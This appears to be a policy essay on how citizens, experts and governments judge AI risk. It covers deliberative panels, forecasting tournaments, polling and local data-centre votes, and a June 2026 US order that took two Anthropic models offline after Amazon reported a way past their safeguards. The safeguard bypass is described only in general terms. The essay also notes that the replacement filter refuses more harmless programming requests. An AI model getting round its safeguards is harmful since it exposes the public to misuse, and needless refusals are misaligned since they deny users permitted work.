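In Brazil, support for chatbots using past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.1 points more on a ten-point scale among participants than among controls. The researchers made 36 such comparisons in each country, 144 in all. Thirty were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. So the weekend changed some opinions but left most roughly the same.

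The control groups make this much better evidence than a simple before-and-after survey, but only 39% of the people invited to the forum attended, whereas 74% of the controls finished. Even before the discussions, the Germans who attended were a full point less supportive than the controls of letting people use chatbots for romance.

Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative. The group matched the population fairly well in age and sex, but about 60% of the Americans in it had already used ChatGPT or something similar. The Pew Research Center had found three months earlier that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT, so the weekend event about chatbots apparently attracted people who already liked them.

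A Norwegian experiment handled this problem better. In *Enhancing public sector AI*, Arnesen describes how researchers recruited 207 people from the national population register and had some discuss AI in government and the rest discuss carbon capture, so both groups consisted of people willing to spend five hours in an online discussion. Those who discussed AI reported larger gains in knowledge and became more favourable to using it in decisions about sick leave, refugees and parole. However, self-reported gains are weaker evidence of learning than quiz results.

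Participants in the Swiss assembly and the 2023 Meta forum also grew more positive about AI. Learning about the technology may have removed unfounded fears, or organisers who like AI may have written encouraging briefings, in which case the sceptics are right about framing. The Norwegian results count somewhat against the second explanation, since the researchers had no product to sell. Giving similar panels different briefings on the same question would test the two explanations, but none of these projects did that.

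### What people mean by risk

Even well-informed people may disagree with experts because they care about other things. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky, and he reported the results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first and X-rays twenty-second, while experts ranked nuclear power twentieth and X-rays seventh.

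The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. The others ranked nuclear power first even though they thought it killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, so their ranking did not simply reflect a mistake about deaths. Slovic found that people worry more about a danger if it inspires dread, because it is catastrophic, involuntary or hard to control. They also worry more if it is new, invisible or slow to show its effects.

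People's dread of some risks partly reflects a reasonable judgement about values. It makes sense to mind a risk more if someone else imposes it for their own profit, or if it could kill a whole town at once. But dread can also make a disaster seem likelier than it is. A panel considering an AI threshold should therefore get the experts' probability estimate first, then discuss how much worse an epidemic is than the same number of separate deaths. If members only say how risky a model feels, nobody can tell whether they are judging how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be.

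### Experts on the same test

Specialists are also vulnerable to framing. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 84% of the doctors chose surgery when told that 90% of patients survived the first month after it, but only half chose it when told that 10% died. Specialists' judgments also seem to depend on who employs them. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Slovic and two colleagues found that industry toxicologists thought chemicals were safer than university toxicologists did.

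Long discussion doesn't reliably bring experts to agreement either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events) spent months debating dangers to humanity. The institute paid them for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

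The institute then put 11 people who were worried about AI together with 11 sceptics for two months. At first the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. They finished at 20% and 0.12%, so the worried group's figure was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. These estimates cover all AI for most of a century, so they are of little use for judging any single model. But they suggest that a panel of well-informed specialists may still disagree on a number after arguing in good faith.

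Superforecasters and experts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on maths problems and other benchmarks. The researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

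The newest figures come from a survey in May and June 2026, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked for the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the general public. So here the public expected less harm than the specialists did, which is hard to square with the idea that ordinary people are the nervous ones. (A person may of course find 35% quite frightening.)

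The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Medians don't show how much individuals disagree, but even the typical expert's estimate depends heavily on a forecast of AI progress, which experts have often got wrong.

People can know a lot about AI without knowing much about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them worried least about catastrophe. Learning about the risks may make people worry, or worried people may read more about them. In either case, a standards body that hired only for engineering skill would probably judge the risks differently from one that hired safety researchers.

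Experts do not agree on the value judgements either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the 166 specialists surveyed thought neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but the specialists reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold. The choice of threshold can also be informal. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the researchers had planned to count losses of $10 billion as catastrophic, but raised the figure to $100 billion after six experts in a trial thought it was too low compared with the other levels. California's legislators had chosen a threshold of $1 billion.

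### Choosing a number

None of these AI panels set a numerical risk threshold or decided whether a particular model could go on sale, and no other AI panel appears to have done either by early December 2026. A 2023 exercise with OpenAI, described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, came closest to designing tests. Members of the public were especially worried that people would rely too much on systems they did not understand, so the organisers recommended a test for overreliance. According to the Citizens Foundation (2023), OpenAI attended a discussion with six participants and considered the findings as part of its wider work on public input. A lab that tested only for hacking and virology skills would have missed this concern, but the people consulted did not say how much overreliance would be too much.

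Health care offers a better precedent for the public judging numerical thresholds. NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments are worth their cost, generally approved those costing up to £20,000 or £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. In 2008 it asked its Citizens Council, a standing panel of 30 members of the public, when it should go higher. Members discussed the question sensibly and listed several circumstances in which it should. But they were adjusting a figure officials had already chosen, and £30,000 is much easier to picture than a probability of one in a thousand.

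People find small probabilities hard to judge. When asked what they would pay for a safer car, they often give nearly the same answer whether it would prevent one death in 10,000 or one in 20,000. Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham found in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (2001) that people distinguished between such risks much better when shown them as coloured dots on a page of 25,000 dots. A public panel on AI could be shown a 0.1% risk threshold the same way, as 25 coloured dots.

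A government could fairly easily test whether a panel can set such a threshold. It could give several panels the same evaluator's report on an existing model, with half the copies stating how often the safeguards worked and the other half how often they failed. If the panels' thresholds depended on which version they read, that would be a strong argument for having someone else set the threshold. Some of the panels should consist of biosecurity specialists, since they might do no better than members of the public.

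## Speed and secrecy: the June 2026 order that took two models offline

The order against Anthropic's models in June came about a day after officials received a warning. They acted on unpublished evidence, using a law that nobody had previously applied to AI model access. A citizens' panel needs weeks to reach a conclusion, and a legislature usually needs much longer. The order is therefore a good test of whether the public can control decisions made this fast.

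### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

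*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from several news reports. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that the company's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. One unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. On Friday, officials called Anthropic and, according to a source familiar with the company, gave it 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

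A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. From then on Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

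Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that even the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in the shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of about 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

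*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change. Anthropic now works under conditions it negotiated with a minister, and no legislature has voted on them.

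Anthropic also trained a new filter to block the method Amazon reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter succeeds in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

The government holds Anthropic responsible for the order. David Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the flaw. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness". FOX Business also reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the underlying model.

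According to Anthropic, officials set a deadline in their first call but gave no details. On the day of the order, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Its later tests showed that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. A source close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

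*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. He could have been willing to fix the flaw while refusing to take the model down in the meantime, so the accounts are partly compatible.

The two sides also seem to have applied different kinds of threshold. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, which implies a capability threshold. If users can bypass the safeguards on such a model at all, people may reasonably worry about what else it could be made to do. Anthropic considered how much risk this particular bypass added. A very dangerous model with a minor bypass can fail the first test and pass the second.

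The accounts conflict on whether the bypass gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public evidence does not settle the question. Most of what is known about the tests comes from Anthropic. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. That would be a strong reason to hurry, but Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

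### A licence requirement by private letter

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice and comment. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS had never issued one as broad as this.

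Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

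Both apply to exports, so the legal dispute is mostly about whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as sending the technology to that person's home country. If an Anthropic engineer from France copies the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up), that is probably a deemed export. But a French customer who types in a question receives only an answer, not the weights.

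The department's own past opinions are the best argument against the order. Mayer Brown points to three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which hold that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software, noting that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs even though an engineer with enough time can reconstruct something like the source code from them. The order also covered Canadians, which does not match a regulation that concerns particular countries.

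The case for the order is less clear-cut but has some merit. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein finds a plausible legal framework for it. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. A model's answers could therefore count as technology if they help someone build such a tool. A ban on all foreign access would then be a justified precaution if the safeguards were too weak to block those answers. The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival lab trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese labs do this.

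The arguments against seem stronger for a worldwide ban, and the arguments in favour would better support a narrower order about hacking, but no court has decided. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with programmers in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped its case once the models came back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The 2018 Act will also make it harder for the next company to sue, because it exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary law under which courts review agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

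In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to a House committee that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not need their approval, even if it covers every foreigner in the world. Lutnick was not the only official involved, since Treasury and White House officials had spent that Friday on the telephone with Anthropic, but no other department had to put its agreement or doubts in writing.

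Kessler denied that the order resulted from a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. These statements could both be true if CAISI tested the safeguards only after the order, or if it thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for such a capable model. A published assessment would show which explanation is correct.

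The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not mean more national security.

### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which calls this the first such request made before a release. A source said the model was about as capable as Mythos. On 26 June OpenAI opened it to government-approved organisations, around 20 of them according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the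 White House then cleared a general release for 9 July.

OpenAI's safety framework would not have required this. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company had found the model stayed below its "critical" threshold for hacking. The government therefore applied a stricter threshold than OpenAI's, but did not publish it.

OpenAI said it limited the preview at the government's request, and it told reporters that the arrangement was voluntary. That was legally true, but the request came two weeks after a competitor's best models had gone offline, and OpenAI must have known what might follow a refusal. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in the president's executive order.

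A voluntary arrangement of this kind can be harder to challenge than an order. OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and got feedback, so a hospital left waiting had no decision to appeal and no published criteria to meet.

### Scoring the two interventions

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Commerce Secretary, with Treasury and White House officials involved | Two White House offices asked and OpenAI agreed |
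| Legal basis | Export control law, disputed | None needed for a request |
| Published standard | None | None |
| Reasons given | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, in a private letter | Security concerns, mostly through unnamed sources |
| Appeal | A licence application to the same department, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds | None, because there was no order |
| Disclosure | Reporters obtained the letters; Anthropic published its own account | OpenAI announced the limits |

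The order against Anthropic has some input legitimacy. Voters elected the president, the Senate confirmed Lutnick, and Congress passed the 2018 Act. This democratic basis is weaker than it looks, because Congress was not thinking of chatbots in 2018 and the House evidently believed in January that existing law gave no power over remote access. The foreigners whom the order named were not represented at any of these steps. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that others can unplug any infrastructure they control.

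The episode does worst on throughput legitimacy. Anthropic could not have known beforehand what result would lead to a recall, because no standard existed. It also had little chance to respond to the evidence before the order took effect. Outsiders learned what Lutnick had written only because someone showed the letter to journalists.

It is hard to judge whether the order did more good than harm. Going 19 days without two models was a small loss if Chinese hackers were about to exploit the flaw. But if weaker models could do the same things, the order protected almost nobody and took a good tool away from people who defend networks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of whom presumably wanted the tool back, took the second view and asked the government to lift the restrictions. The new filter is a real improvement, though Anthropic's side maintains that the company was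 always ready to fix the problem.

Schmidt's point that a bad procedure discredits good results applies here. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right. Sacks denied any connection between the disputes, and he may have been telling the truth, but he had no published standard to point to in support.

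### Why an official might have to act first

John Locke thought rulers needed "prerogative", a power to act for the public good where the law is silent and sometimes against it, because legislatures are too slow and cannot foresee everything. A warning about a dangerous model is close to the cases he had in mind. Officials may have only hours before a criminal or a foreign government finds the flaw, and explaining their concerns publicly may show attackers where to look.

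It can also be right to act on a warning that is probably wrong. Suppose officials put the chance that a flaw is serious at 10%. A serious flaw would do 100 units of damage for every day the model stays up, and a shutdown costs 5 units a day. Shutting the model down saves, on average,

0.10 × 100 − 5 = 5 units a day.

Now suppose that three days of testing bring the chance down to 2%. The same sum gives

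0.02 × 100 − 5 = −3,

so officials should switch the model back on. The argument for acting quickly on weak evidence is thus also an argument for checking the evidence quickly afterwards. Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials at the Commerce Department by 15 June, but Fable 5 stayed offline for another two weeks. The government could reply that the danger was real until the new filter was ready, and nobody outside can check.

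Some judges are willing to defer to the executive on such questions. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's label. MeriTalk quotes its reasoning, which weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. In September, a divided panel of the same court upheld the Pentagon's decision, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. These rulings give the executive strong legal support, but they concerned which products the military and its contractors use, and a government has much more freedom to choose what it buys than to restrict what everyone else buys.

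A parallel case in California shows the danger of deferring too readily to the government. The Pentagon had partly justified its actions by claiming that Anthropic would keep a back door into models running on national security systems. The weakness of that claim emerged only because a judge asked for the evidence. The whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after most of the penalties had been imposed, and the government backed away from the back-door claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had shown no urgency that would excuse denying it a hearing first. The Washington case arose under a different statute, so the two rulings do not strictly contradict each other.

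### Keeping a fast decision under control

The most obvious remedy is to write the rules beforehand, so that the slow work is done when nobody is in a hurry. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. With the first score, both sides would have seen in June what they disagreed about. A neutral laboratory could then have given the same tasks to weaker models, as Anthropic later did, and perhaps settled the matter in days.

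A scale does not set the score at which the government may act, however, and the companies should not decide that alone. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly to give government scientists and security agencies six months to publish hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, would add strict default rules that take effect if the agencies miss their deadlines. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984 by threatening to ban the burial of untreated waste if regulators failed to write standards in time. Such a threat gives an industry that would normally benefit from delay a reason to want the standards finished.

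Rules written in advance will sometimes miss the danger that arises, so officials also need the power to act provisionally. But courts are slow, so it matters that the company currently has to go to court to challenge such an action. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic won its first court order on 26 March, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, which was fast by the usual standards. The June shutdown lasted 19 days, so a ruling that took as long would have come about a week after it ended.

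If an order expired after seven days without a judge's approval, the government would have to go to court to extend it. Lutnick would have had until 19 June to show a judge why Fable 5 should stay offline. A 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have covered the whole June shutdown, unless Anthropic had won a quick hearing. Seven days may be too short for a complicated biological test, but a judge could grant more time if the testers explained what they still had to do.

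The judge would need to see the evidence, including the secret part. Commercial secrets are easier to handle than classified information, since courts often let outside lawyers and experts read them if they agree to keep them confidential. Much of the evidence in June was commercial. It came from one private company's test of another's product, and Anthropic soon saw the report. Only the suspicion about Chinese hackers sounds like something officials would have had to classify.

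Classified evidence is harder to handle because the accused party may not see it. America's secret surveillance court usually heard only from the government, and between 1979 and 2012 it rejected just 11 of roughly 34,000 applications. Officials say they revise or withdraw weak applications before the court can reject them, but so few rejections are still a reason for concern. In 2015 Congress provided for outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases. Britain has special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and speak for the person who may not, but who generally cannot discuss the case with that person once they have seen it. This would be a serious handicap in an AI case, because the engineers who built a model are usually best able to spot a mistake about it. A cleared technical expert from another institution, or a few cleared engineers at each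 lab, would help.

Publishing the reasons afterwards is much less risky for the government than publishing them at the time. Just Security suggested that Commerce explain what threat it was addressing, what a developer must do to remove it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions. By 30 June a filter was blocking the reported method, so describing the danger in general terms would have given attackers little help. A law could require the government to publish such a statement within, say, 30 days of the end of any order, and let a judge approve the parts that stay secret. The law should also cover requests like the one to OpenAI, because otherwise officials will prefer requests to orders.

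Disclosure lets other developers learn what the standard is and lets the next official know that the reasons will become public, though it does not undo a mistaken shutdown.

A standing citizens' assembly could review the use of emergency powers every year without months of preparation each time, but it would have trouble with secret evidence. Members would need security clearances, which the United States normally grants only to citizens and may refuse because of debts, drug use or relatives abroad. The remaining members would no longer represent the population as a whole, and the agencies under review would have helped choose them. An assembly would do better to use the published reasons and a cleared judge's statement of whether the secret evidence supports those reasons.

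## What public opposition to AI consists of

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, polled 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June, just before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. News Radio 1470's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 68% supported a formal review process for advanced models. The Star-Telegram reports that the question was about review before a wide release, and that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats were in favour.

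People have expressed opposition to AI in polls, but they have also voted against data centres (buildings full of computers that run AI and other internet services), marched, signed open letters and paid for election campaigns. They don't all want the same thing. A voter who wants a lower electricity bill and one who fears an engineered epidemic may both vote against a data centre, but only the second cares much about how CAISI tests a model.

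### What people tell pollsters

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the US and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

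Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in the same week. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story, 81% put safety before innovation, and nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could catch up. If the pollsters asked about AI development and data centres in one question, the 63% includes some people who mainly wanted to stop a data centre.

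Many people distrust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% did not trust the leaders of the AI industry. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. But 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

More Americans say AI is bad for society than say it is bad for them personally. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) puts the figures at 57% and 49%, from an October survey of 2,545 adults. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that a majority of Americans use AI at least once a day, but regular use doesn't seem to reassure people much. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 48% of daily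 users are worried about AI, close to the figure for all Americans. It also reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries do. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. The survey took place well before this year's break-ins by AI agents, so opinion abroad may have changed since.

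### How the wording changes the answers

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could pose an existential threat to humanity. Two weeks later, only 33% of respondents in the ABC survey saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Both figures may be accurate, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can be very concerned without calling the risk high.

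Questions about the political parties show a similar effect. In the Associated Press poll, 39% said that neither party could be trusted on AI, while ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) put the figure at 49%. The margins of error were 2.9 and 2.8 points, so the margin for the difference is about

√(2.9² + 2.8²) ≈ 4 points,

and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 10. But about 17% in the first poll trusted both parties equally, against 6% in the second. Adding the two answers together gives 56% and 55%. So a little over half the public preferred neither party in both polls, and the format probably affected how many of them expressed this as distrust.

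Support for a pause may also depend on the alternative. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. These are loyal supporters of a president who opposes slowing down, so the result can't be applied to everyone else. Still, some people who want rules may not want development to stop until the rules are ready.

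Quinnipiac also found that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but this doesn't show what they would choose if that conflicted with safety. In an earlier Fox News poll that made registered voters choose, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Researchers at the University of Maryland (2025) found that people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties supported five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. The general wish for caution therefore seems solid, although the exact percentages are unreliable.

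It is much less clear how strongly people feel. In Boudreau's survey, only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, although that was more than double the December figure. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues among 1,502 registered voters. Yet *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) cites a poll from the day after the November election in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Concern may have grown during the campaign, but people choosing from a list also have to weigh AI against issues such as the cost of living, while anyone asked about a single issue can call it important.

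### Who should test the models

Most people support outside oversight of AI in nearly every form pollsters describe. Austin also cites Quinnipiac's finding that 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. A survey in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* found strong support in political battlegrounds for a government-designed safety test.

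Supporters of a standards body could cite the first result, and supporters of a federal agency the other two. But they would largely be citing the same people. If the 86% and the 74% came from one population, at least

86 + 74 − 100 = 60%

would support both. These polls therefore can't settle whether Hassabis's standards body is better than a federal regulator.

Opinion divides when pollsters name several possible overseers. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports that 54% of voters thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility, while 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of the states. The 54% looks odd beside the 74% who distrust the industry's leaders, but people may have meant that companies have a duty to behave well, not that they should have the final say. The Annenberg Public Policy Center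 asked only about federal and state governments, and 52% wanted the federal government to lead.

Gold reports a poll in which voters in both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. Hardly anyone would choose billionaires over the public, so the result doesn't show whether people want a citizens' assembly, a referendum or an ordinary law.

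*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a British survey of about 3,500 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, came closer to asking about deployment blocks. In it, 88% thought it important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. That is strong support for the power that Anthropic would give an agency and OpenAI would not, though the question did not cover the possible downsides of a block or who would judge the harm.

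AI experts disagree with the public mainly about the benefits. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. On jobs, 64% of the public expected losses, compared with 39% of experts. But the two groups were almost equally likely to worry that government regulation would be too lax (58% of the public and 56% of experts). The experts surveyed were not noticeably keener on light regulation, although experts who expect more from AI may be willing to accept more risk for it.

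### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments.

Ohio had 21 of the measures that Trapnell (2026) covers in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Granville, Piqua and three other places there approved outright bans, while four others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. A Wisconsin community chose to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some measures were only advisory, including one in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80% voted against data centres but the city council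 can still approve one.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development overall, and that more than half of the measures started as citizen initiatives. These towns may not be typical, because a town is more likely to hold such a vote if people there have already organised against data centres. The national figures are similar, though. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% strongly opposed one.

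An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mahoney that people nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres. Others worried about water, air pollution, noise and land use. Mahoney traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from an xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. Some of this opposition is negotiable. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that support for statewide bans weakens if companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage.

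Data centres also featured in elections to Congress. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. But nobody voted on a testing regime or a risk threshold. A ban on data centres in Piqua stops a company from building one there, but the company can still release its next model from computers elsewhere.

### Marches, letters and campaign money

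Protesters have asked more directly for AI safety. Photographs in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) show people marching through central London on 21 November to call for it. A photograph with Ortutay and Sanders' story shows a small group outside New York's City Hall on 5 October, demanding restrictions on AI before a council hearing. Protests show that some people care enough to take part, but not how many others agree with them.

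Open letters have drawn more people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed. The July 2026 letter was signed by over 1,000 lab employees, who know the technology from their own work and are also members of the public.

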